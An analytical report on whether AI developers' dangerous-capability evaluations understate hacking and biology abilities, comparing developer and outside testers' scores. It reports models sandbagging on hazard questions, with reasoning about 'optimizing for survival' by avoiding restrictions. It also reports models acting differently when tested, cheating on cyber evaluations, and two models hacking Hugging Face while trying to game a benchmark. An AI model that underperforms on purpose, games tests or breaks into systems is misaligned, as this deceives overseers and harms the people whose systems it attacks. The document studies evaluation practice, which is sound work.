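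Roon gave two reasons. OpenAI had to write these cards more often because progress was so fast, and the hazard evaluations were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what the models could do. This is an informal post by one employee, who may not have worked on the tests, but it comes close to an insider's description of the suspected asymmetry.

The second reason also reverses the priorities. A test meant to certify safety needs the more thorough search, because weak elicitation can make the certification wrong.

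The card rated the model Low for hacking and for autonomy. Mowshowitz suspected poor elicitation on both, partly because METR had the same problem in its own tests of o1. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had trained the model to use. Outside testers can therefore get a score that is too low for the same technical reasons as a developer, so agreement between their results doesn't prove that either tested well.

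Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had no substantive answer two days later. But OpenAI's next card of this kind, published for o3-mini less than two months after o1's release, was better. It listed the versions tested and identified the results that came from an earlier one. OpenAI ran most of the evaluations on the final model.

### Four causes of a low score

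When a dangerous-capability score is too low, the developer may have tested weakly on purpose, neglected the test because a launch date was close, or done its best with the methods it had. The model may also have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The table lists evidence that would favour each explanation and reasons to distrust that evidence.

| Cause | Evidence for it | How the evidence could mislead |
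|---|---|---|
| Deliberate weak testing | Messages telling staff to stop early; budgets cut after a high first result; a method in use on general benchmarks but missing from similar hazard evaluations | The method may not suit the hazard test |
| Neglect under time pressure | Cheap, well-known steps missing; similar mistakes on tests where the developer wanted a high score; a quick correction | Managers choose the deadlines and the staffing |
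| Honest technical limits | Records of serious attempts; outsiders with the same tools do no better; the successful method appeared later | Outsiders may lack time or information |
| Sandbagging by the model | A little training on the task produces a sudden jump; the model's written reasoning mentions scoring low to avoid restrictions | Training may teach a new skill, and written reasoning may be incomplete |

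The o1 episode looks most like neglect. The released model was available, any careful reader could see the mistake, and OpenAI changed its practice soon afterwards. An employee's public explanation also suggested haste. This doesn't rule out a motive, because a company under pressure still chooses which work gets less care.

The incentive may operate mostly through neglect. If a company assigns ten engineers to its coding benchmark and two to its virology test, the two can work honestly and still run out of time, and internal messages will contain nothing incriminating.

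Testers have now observed a model sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would reward doing so. In some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI published these findings in the model's card. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are also increasingly likely to recognise that they are taking a test and to behave differently as a result. This can affect an independent tester's results as much as the developer's. If a model sandbags for both, their scores may agree and still be far too low.

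A low score alone doesn't show its cause. A model that scores 20% with one attempt and a small token budget will score 20% whether the testers chose those settings to protect a launch date, copied them from last year's test or had nothing better. Evidence of a motive has to come from records of how the testers made their choices, or from a comparison with tests on which the same developer wanted a high score.

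### The retest gap and the asymmetry

In an independent re-evaluation, someone other than a model's developer tests the model on the same or a comparable task. The retest gap is the independent score minus the developer's score on the same test. A positive gap means the outsider elicited better performance from the model than the developer did.

A positive retest gap on a hazard evaluation is weak evidence by itself, because outsiders often test later and with better tools. The asymmetry, defined as the retest gap on hazard evaluations minus the retest gap on general benchmarks, corrects for this by using the general benchmarks as a control. If newer tools raise both kinds of score equally, the asymmetry is zero. The incentive argument implies that it should be positive, with outsiders improving on the developer's hazard scores more than on its general ones.

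Percentage points are a poor unit for this subtraction. A rise from 50% to 54% is modest, whereas a rise from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of a model's errors, yet both are four points. Log-odds handle this better. For a score *p*, the log-odds are

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale the rise from 50% to 54% is 0.16 and the rise from 95% to 99% is 1.65.

Now take two invented retests of one model. On a biology test the developer reported 40% and an outsider gets 55%. On a coding test the developer reported 70% and the outsider gets 74%. The retest gaps are

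$$L(0.55) - L(0.40) = 0.20 - (-0.41) = 0.61$$

$$L(0.74) - L(0.70) = 1.05 - 0.85 = 0.20$$

and the asymmetry is 0.61 − 0.20 = 0.41. In plainer terms, the outsider multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 in biology and 1.2 in coding.

This looks like a clear result, but chance could easily produce it. If each of the four scores came from a separate set of *n* questions, the standard error of the asymmetry would be

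$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{1}{n\,p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

With 100 questions in each set, the error is 0.43, slightly more than the asymmetry. With 1,000 questions it falls to 0.13, about a third of the asymmetry. Using the same questions for the developer's test and the retest also reduces the noise, because a hard question is hard both times. Many hazard evaluations are small, though (OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions), so a single retest will rarely be conclusive. A consistent pattern across many retests would be much more convincing.

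Scores of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so a common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts before converting them. The reason for a zero also matters, since o3-mini's 0% came from confusion over tools.

### What spoils the comparison

Many retests use a different version of the model. If the developer tested an early snapshot and the outsider tests the finished product, the gap between their scores includes the effect of extra training. An outsider who tests the public product may also face refusals and blocks that the developer had removed for its own tests. These can lower the outsider's score and so hide a weak test by the developer.

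Subtracting the general gap removes the effect of later tools only if they raise both scores equally, and AISI's results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer ran a hacking test and HealthBench with small budgets, and an outsider repeated both with very large ones. The hacking score would rise and the HealthBench score would hardly move, so the asymmetry would be large and positive even if the developer had treated both tests the same way. A hacking test should therefore be compared with a coding benchmark, in which the model can also run programs and correct its mistakes, and a written biology test with other written questions.

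Tests with the same name may differ in their details. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes using 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for o3-mini. Epoch AI also limits each model to 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of stored text that the model rereads. It has not seen models reach those limits often enough to matter much, but a small gap between a first test and a retest could still come from the choice of tasks.

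Selective publication can make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose a developer's hazard scores are accurate on average, so the true retest gap is zero, and individual retest gaps scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds. If outsiders publish only when they beat the developer's score by more than 0.3, about one retest in six will be published, and the average published gap will be 0.46. The same outsiders may publish routine coding retests whatever the result, since leaderboards list every model. The difference between the published hazard and coding gaps would then come entirely from which results people find interesting enough to publish.

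Some testers also have a commercial interest in the result. A company that sells protection against AI-driven attacks benefits when models look dangerous, while a testing company that relies on developers for contracts and early access has a reason not to embarrass them. Because these interests favor opposite results, a reader should ask which result would have benefited the tester's business, and give more weight to one that would not.

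### One test, two uses

The cleanest check compares the developer's own results. Sometimes a developer uses one test both to market a model and to assess its danger, and publishes both scores on the same day. A difference between them can't be due to later tools or a rival's agenda, as it could be if an outsider had produced one of the scores. If the developer tries less hard when a high score is unwelcome, the score in the launch post should be higher than the one in the system card.

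Three pairs of documents allow something like this check. None shows an advertised score higher than the hazard score on tasks known to be identical, and one clearly shows the opposite.

OpenAI's launch post for o3-mini included a chart showing the model's SWE-bench Verified score as 48.9%. The system card, released the same day, gave 61% with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI (2025) also mentioned the 61% in the text of the launch post, calling it "maximum capability elicitation". The hazard score, from the system card, was 0.49 higher in log-odds. OpenAI cited the benchmark as its reason for raising the model's autonomy rating to Medium, the first time any of its models had reached that level.

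This counts against the suspicion, though perhaps less than it seems to. Under its framework at the time, OpenAI could still sell a model rated Medium, but not one that remained High after safeguards, so it lost little by reporting honestly. The 61% also came from a slightly different version of the model than the one released.

The same card contains a hint in the other direction. OpenAI had a scaffold that let nearly the same model edit and debug files well enough to score 61% on a famous benchmark. But on OpenAI's private test of reproducing engineers' code changes, where a high score would not have impressed customers, the model scored 0% because it could not use the tools. Someone could probably have fixed that problem. OpenAI described the failure openly and suggested the cause, which doesn't look like concealment, but it put better engineering into the test that had marketing value.

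Claude Opus 4's two scores on SWE-bench Verified make a less useful comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* advertised a score of 72.5% and called Opus 4 the world's best coding model. In Anthropic's system card, the same model solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 tasks, or 40%, below a 50% threshold. Those 42 tasks were the hardest in the benchmark, each likely to take an engineer more than an hour. If the advertised score covered all 500 tasks, Opus 4 solved about 362 of them. Subtracting the 16.6 leaves about 346 of the other 458, or 76%. A model could plausibly solve 76% of the easier tasks and 40% of the hardest ones, so Anthropic may have used identical settings for both runs. Outsiders can't tell without the advertised run's results on those 42 tasks.

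Beebom's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* mentions that Opus 4 also had a SWE-bench score using parallel computation, which works on several attempts at once. But for the 42 hard tasks, the card gives only an average over ten runs. The parallel method would have had to add 4.4 solved tasks for the model to reach 50%.

Anthropic can defend using the average, because its threshold was about completing such work reliably. It also had little to gain from a low score. Opus 4 had already passed the other test for the same threshold, which required writing an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Crossing the threshold mainly meant that Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place, and it was activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 anyway.

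OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability differently in two documents published on the same day. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), the launch post, includes capture-the-flag challenges in a table of selling points. The new model scored 77.6%, about ten points above the 67.4% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In the system card, which covers the model's safety, OpenAI wrote that the new model matched the old one on professional capture-the-flag challenges, "suggesting no material change in peak CTF performance".

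The number of attempts may explain this. The card counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds within 12 attempts, and the launch table doesn't give the number of attempts or the set of challenges. Consider a challenge that the old model solves in one attempt out of three and the new model in one out of two. After 12 independent attempts, their chances of at least one success are

$$1 - (2/3)^{12} \approx 99.2\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - (1/2)^{12} \approx 99.98\%$$

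A real gain in reliability almost disappears under the more generous setting. If this is what happened, the hazard evaluation used that setting, which hid the improvement.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, and did not use the flat result to call the model safe. It had also featured a hacking test, the professional capture-the-flag test, in its earlier launch post for GPT-5.2-Codex, which it rated below High. A company that wanted above all to keep its hacking scores low would be unlikely to advertise them. OpenAI's choice to do so fits the prediction that the incentive to under-elicit weakens or reverses when a dangerous ability helps sell the model.

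## Cybersecurity: what outside testers found

Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability to retest, because a captured flag or a crashed program proves success and any competent team can build tools for a model. But none of the best-known cases cleanly measures the gap between a developer's score and an outsider's on the same tasks, because outsiders usually bring their own. In the only close rerun, from 2024, the first score came from a company that hadn't made the model.

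### Google's rerun of Meta's benchmark

Meta published the benchmark CyberSecEval 2 in 2024. Some of its tests use small programs with memory bugs, which let a carefully chosen input overwrite data the program relies on. In the "advanced memory corruption" tests, the model has to write an input that crashes the program. In the "buffer overflow" tests, the input has to make the program print a score that normal use can't produce. Every model did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

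Glazunov and Brand, of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, thought Meta's format was unrealistically hard. It showed each model the whole program and accepted only a final answer, with no written reasoning and no chance to try anything out. People who look for bugs work by guessing, testing and guessing again, so Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold that let the model browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether it had succeeded, in up to 16 steps per attempt. They reported that the top scores rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflow and from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption.

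Those jumps combine several changes, which the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo help to separate:

| Setting | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt, one attempt, rerun by Google | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| The same with a better crash detector | – | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with the detector) |
| Google's scaffold, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
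| Google's scaffold, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The scaffold accounted for most of the improvement on buffer overflow, the GPT-4 Turbo result that Barnett and Thiergart cite to show how much a scaffold can matter. The memory corruption result is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 Turbo started from 0.16, so the 0.24 may be another model's score. With one attempt, the crash detector alone doubled the score and the scaffold added only 0.04. Some of the programs also had an easy flaw that Meta hadn't intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for Meta's prompt with the detector and the same 20 attempts.

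Meta had little to gain from a low score for GPT-4 Turbo, since it would never have to pay for safeguards on OpenAI's model. A general finding that language models were poor hackers did suit Meta, which gave away its own models' weights. But using a single prompt and a single answer is also the quickest way to test many models, which is enough to explain the format. Google had its own interests, since it sells competing models and wanted a bug-finding tool, but it didn't present the result as alarming. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed to improve substantially before they would matter to working security researchers.

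Meta's format therefore hid much of a model's ability without a strong motive behind it, as the AI Security Institute's token cap later did.

### GPT-5 and the comparison with o3

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and, in its system card, described the main version, gpt-5-thinking, as comparable to o3 at hacking and below the High threshold. The model did no better than its predecessors on capture-the-flag challenges. It also failed all 30 unaided tries at each of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks. OpenAI gave its usual caution that such results were probably lower bounds.

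One result in the card lends that caution some support. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, beat the full model on the network attacks. It completed one of them twice without help, and with hints it became the first OpenAI model to complete a harder one. OpenAI thought this was likely because the full model's runs were typically shorter. If the full model lost because it stopped sooner, its score probably understates its ability. An obvious next step would have been to make it run longer, but OpenAI reported no such attempt in the card's cybersecurity section.

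OpenAI had also hired Pattern Labs, a security company later renamed Irregular, which tested GPT-5 on its own challenges. GPT-5 solved several that o3 had failed and did better on those that both could solve. It completed 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, which supported OpenAI's rating.

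Irregular added in its own short account that GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but then didn't follow it. That could be a real weakness, or one that better prompting would remove.

A week after the launch, XBOW published a stronger-sounding challenge. The company sells automated penetration testing, in which clients pay for attacks on their own systems. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79% when the company switched its product to GPT-5. On live websites, the product broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The median number of steps it needed to build an attack fell from 24 to 17.

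XBOW's figures compare GPT-5 with the mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models that its product previously used, whereas OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on its own challenges. Both companies could therefore be right. A retest gap can't be calculated, because OpenAI never published a score on XBOW's benchmark and XBOW never ran its product on OpenAI's challenges.

The comparison doesn't measure the value of XBOW's scaffold either, although the post gives the scaffold much of the credit. XBOW changed only the model, so the 24 points measure the effect of that change. To measure the scaffold, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark without it. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment. They mentioned getting little out of o3 in their system, which suggests that GPT-5 was well ahead of o3 when both had good tools. But they gave no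 score for o3, and they had a product to promote.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities, entered GPT-5 in three live hacking contests. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model finished 25th of 368 active teams in the hardest one. The organisers had written new challenges, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. But people pasted the tasks into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding tool, and gave the model the error message when a solution failed. The detailed examples used GPT-5 Pro, which does more computation than the version in OpenAI's tests.

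A rank is also hard to compare with a success rate, because a team can place well in a difficult contest while failing most of the tasks. GPT-5 solved ten challenges across the three contests. Reworr and colleagues want governments to restrict the release of model weights, so an alarming result helps their case. Yet they agreed with OpenAI that AI models couldn't yet carry out a whole operation alone, which was the point that mattered most for OpenAI's rating.

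Together, the outside results suggest that "comparable to o3" understates GPT-5's cyber capability, but none of them shows that the model had reached High.

### The jump from 27% to 76%

Three months later, OpenAI's own numbers rose sharply. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That multiplies the odds of success by about 8.6. (The 27% is not a collapse from the 59% that o3 scored on professional challenges in April, because OpenAI had replaced the challenge set in July and removed trivial tasks.)

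The scoring rule can't explain the rise, since OpenAI made 16 runs at each challenge and allowed 12 attempts for both models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) credits much of the improvement to the newer model's ability to summarise its progress when its working memory fills up and then carry on. OpenAI had trained it to do this, and let it fill that memory up to ten times in the hacking tests. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had badly under-elicited GPT-5.

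The rise therefore reflects both a better model and a longer search. A summarising scaffold might also have raised GPT-5's score in August, because token budgets affect hacking performance so much. But an older model without the special training might have gained much less, and OpenAI published no test that would settle the question.

Irregular's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed less improvement over GPT-5 than OpenAI's own tests did, the opposite of what people usually suspect when developers test for dangerous capabilities. Irregular found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges, while GPT-5 solved 11, and it solved none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved one. Irregular had a scaffold for the summarising feature but not enough time to experiment with it. On OpenAI's simulated networks, the new model passed six of the eight scenarios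 for which OpenAI gave a result, including all four that GPT-5 had failed.

Here the developer elicited more capability from its model than the outside tester did, so a reader who trusted only the independent result would have missed a large advance. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to have noticed the problem, because it recommended continued work to ensure that outside testers elicit the models' full abilities.

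OpenAI still rated the model below High, partly because it didn't exploit flaws in web applications consistently enough, so the better scores did not oblige the company to add safeguards. The scores may also have helped OpenAI commercially. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* describes how OpenAI later promoted a specialised hacking model by comparing it with Anthropic's. This fits the prediction that the incentive to under-elicit a capability reverses when customers will pay for it.

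### Was Claude Mythos Preview overhyped?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating the danger. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

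*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment, Anthropic gave its models known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

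Outsiders couldn't check most of the other claims at the time. More than 99% of the flaws still lacked a fix, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some of its findings, which will let readers confirm later that it had them in April. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The sample doesn't show what older models would have found.

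The best independent check of the public evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to compare models that had taken different tests, then drew a trend line through results since early 2025. Mythos Preview's April score was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

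These intervals overlap, but both include uncertainty about the same trend line, so the difference between the models may be more certain than the overlap suggests. Epoch's reliance on developers for many of the scores is a bigger weakness. However, much of the jump came from four tests, only one of which Anthropic had created.

Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch found strong evidence of a leap in this skill. The evidence of a leap in finding flaws was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, which coincided with Project Glasswing. But the programme also funded an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

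The security startup AISLE offered some support for that view, claiming that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this result would be more persuasive if AISLE's models had searched whole programs. It does show that recognising a flaw, once the right code has been found, may not require a model like Mythos.

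By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is an unusually hard target, though, because experts and other AI scanners had already searched it thoroughly. With few serious flaws left to find, an excellent tool and a fairly good one would produce similar results.

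Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding security flaws, but that its predecessors had been good at it too. Mythos Preview's clearer advantage was in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms, which saves people a great deal of checking. That improvement is real, though less dramatic than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

Some of the argument arose because people were discussing two different versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an early one and a stronger one that Glasswing members received in April. GPT-5.5 was close to the early version, so people who compared those two saw little reason for alarm. Scores on several older benchmarks were also near the maximum, which hid the gap between GPT-5.5 and the stronger version.

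The AI Security Institute's results show the effect of the change. The institute tests models on simulated company networks, where the model starts with access to one machine and has to work through a long chain of attacks. The full attack on one network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. Another network, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial site.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
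| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | none |

The first row comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The version of Mythos Preview tested there also solved 73% of expert capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The newer results come from the Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

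When GPT-5.5 scored 2 out of 10, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing. Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to catch up, but GPT-5.5's result came less than a month after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. The newer Mythos version then reopened the gap, at least on the networks.

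Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models firmly. Two equally good models with nine successes between them in 20 attempts would split those successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time by chance. The networks also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The tests show that Mythos could take over a weakly defended network once it was inside, but the AI Security Institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

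The main part of Anthropic's hazard claim therefore held up in outside testing, and publicising it had cost the company some sales. This doesn't prove that Anthropic tests equally hard for every danger.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI or outside testers had believed such an attack was beyond these models, the incident would be striking evidence of under-elicitation.

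Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that published results had already implied the ability. Sol could consistently take over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, and other models had built reliable attacks on real browser code. Testers had also seen a model try to get into the testing system when a challenge was accidentally impossible.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* provides another part of Epoch's case. With its cyber safeguards off, Sol attacked real software and devices with no planted flaws. It solved 19 of 197 challenges and found several previously unknown flaws, including one that lets a malicious app on certain phones read and change other apps' files. Sol also completed 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, although its average success rate on them was 28%.

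Epoch seems right that the attack was within the range of published results. But Epoch was writing after the incident, and someone reading Irregular's findings beforehand could have been reassured. Irregular described clear limitations against well-defended targets and judged Sol unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. Epoch also cites no scores for the unreleased model, so its argument is much stronger for Sol than for that model.

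A low success rate should have been less reassuring than it sounds, because the risk adds up over repeated runs. If one test run in 1,000 leads to a real break-in, a developer that makes 1,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The public has reason to worry about even a single success, but benchmarks usually measure the success rate.

OpenAI had treated a coding model as High in cybersecurity since February, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records that it extended those safeguards to a general-purpose model in March. So the incident also didn't overturn a reassuring rating of OpenAI's models in general. Finding three unknown flaws and linking them begins to resemble Critical, but one incident can't show success against many well-defended critical systems.

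Hugging Face also shows how a model behaves when it has an easier way to win, which ordinary scores leave out. In July, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a hacking test, breaking into the system that holds the answers can demonstrate a more dangerous skill than the one being measured. A developer that records such a run only as a failure will understate the danger, even if it follows its scoring rules exactly.

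### Results on newer models

Outsiders can test open models without asking the developer, because anyone can download the weights. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute and its American counterpart also jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it too trailed the leading American ones. These tests compare models with each other, but they don't compare an outsider's score for a model with the developer's score for the same model.

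The newest test of closed models used a much harder network. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a company network called Zero Energy. The institute designed the network, reviewed its security and deliberately left no route in, so a model had to find its own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

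GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its success rate in this setting above about 78% with 95% confidence. But the test conditions favored the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team, the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave it a head start. If Sol had the same head start, the error can't fully explain Astra's results. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

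OpenAI had not published its own score for Zero Energy, so the result can't be compared with a developer score. The result is consistent with OpenAI's decision to declare an earlier Astra model Critical in cybersecurity. The institute depended on OpenAI for access to versions without safeguards, which customers can't use.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

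## Biology: what outside testers found

Biology tests leave more room for argument than hacking tests do, because testers have to rely on written questions and harmless laboratory work.

Some critics say that the developers tested weakly and so published scores that were too low. Others say that the scores were already high and the developers called the models safe anyway. Better elicitation would address only the first complaint, because a company could still explain away a high score.

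### High scores and reassuring verdicts

Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades AI companies on safety at the website AI Lab Watch, mainly accuses them of explaining scores away. In June 2025 he reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on their newest models. He concluded that the companies had claimed but not shown that their models lacked dangerous abilities in biology, and he repeated this conclusion that August in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025).

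OpenAI wrote that o3 was close to its High threshold but didn't say which result would have put the model over. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet reliably get users through the hardest stages of making a weapon, and published scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave numerical thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. When it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said models were now too good at one set of biology questions for the set to rule out danger, but in its Claude 4 report it said only that the models were below the threshold on those questions.

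Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of weak elicitation, but he took his examples from tests of AI research. His argument about biology holds even if every published score was accurate.

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Many of its questions include images and depend on tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. METR reports that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialties.

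OpenAI's own tests didn't hide this kind of ability. In July 2025, OpenAI published results for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code, alongside those of older models:

| Test | Human scores | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | All above 40%, even the old GPT-4o |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' consensus | All between 63% and 80% |
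| ProtocolQA | 42% for the median scientist, 54% for the consensus | All below 42% |

OpenAI's virology questions also came from SecureBio, but the human average is too far from 22.1% for the two sets of scores to be compared directly. The table shows how much room a company has to interpret its results, since it can cite ProtocolQA as reassurance while a critic cites the virology test as a warning.

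The ProtocolQA row also includes a correction. In April, one version of o3 scored 43%, just above the median scientist. OpenAI later lowered that figure after removing more contamination, meaning questions whose answers the model had seen in training or could find online. The correction made the model look less dangerous, but it was right, because someone troubleshooting their own failed experiment can't look up the answer.

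SecureBio also tested a version of ChatGPT agent without refusal training. It found the agent roughly as good as o3 except on tasks that required gathering information from many sources, where the agent did better. On ten questions of that kind, chosen because o3 usually failed them, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. A model with a 15% chance on each question would get at least four right about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

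While SecureBio was running two of its private benchmarks, ChatGPT agent apparently changed and began answering after a single short burst of reasoning, often about 15 seconds, instead of searching at length. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. Outsiders who test a developer's live product can therefore under-elicit it even when they are careful. The question sets were also too small and selective to yield a useful retest gap, but nothing in SecureBio's results suggests that OpenAI had badly understated the agent's knowledge.

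### The limits of written tests

Ho and Berg looked at eight developers' biology testing. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing to show whether they tested for biological risk.

A low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little danger, since a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help with it. A high score is harder to interpret, because a real attacker could look up the correct versions of the procedures in ProtocolQA, and because written questions don't test manual skill or the ability to get a laboratory without attracting attention.

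Other kinds of test can cover more of the process, but developers often describe them too vaguely for outsiders to judge. In one Anthropic test, people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon with or without Claude's help. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for serious concern was five times that, or 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, which Anthropic's report didn't explain. The need to keep dangerous details secret is a good reason to withhold some of the marking scheme, but not the maximum score.

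Ho and Berg noted that developers have an incentive to under-test, and suggested that readers might trust outside evaluators more. They thought the tests gave neither strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon nor good grounds for ruling it out.

The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security because they overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate benchmarks. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

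If Brent and McKelvey are right, companies were calling models safe long after the models had become dangerous. But a conversation that experts find accurate doesn't prove that a beginner could have asked the same questions, noticed any errors or done the work. Brent and McKelvey also didn't repeat the developers' tests, so their paper is evidence that companies misjudged the risk, but not that the test scores were too low.

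### Safeguards without proof

If developers had wanted above all to conceal dangerous abilities in biology, their behaviour in the summer of 2025 would be hard to explain.

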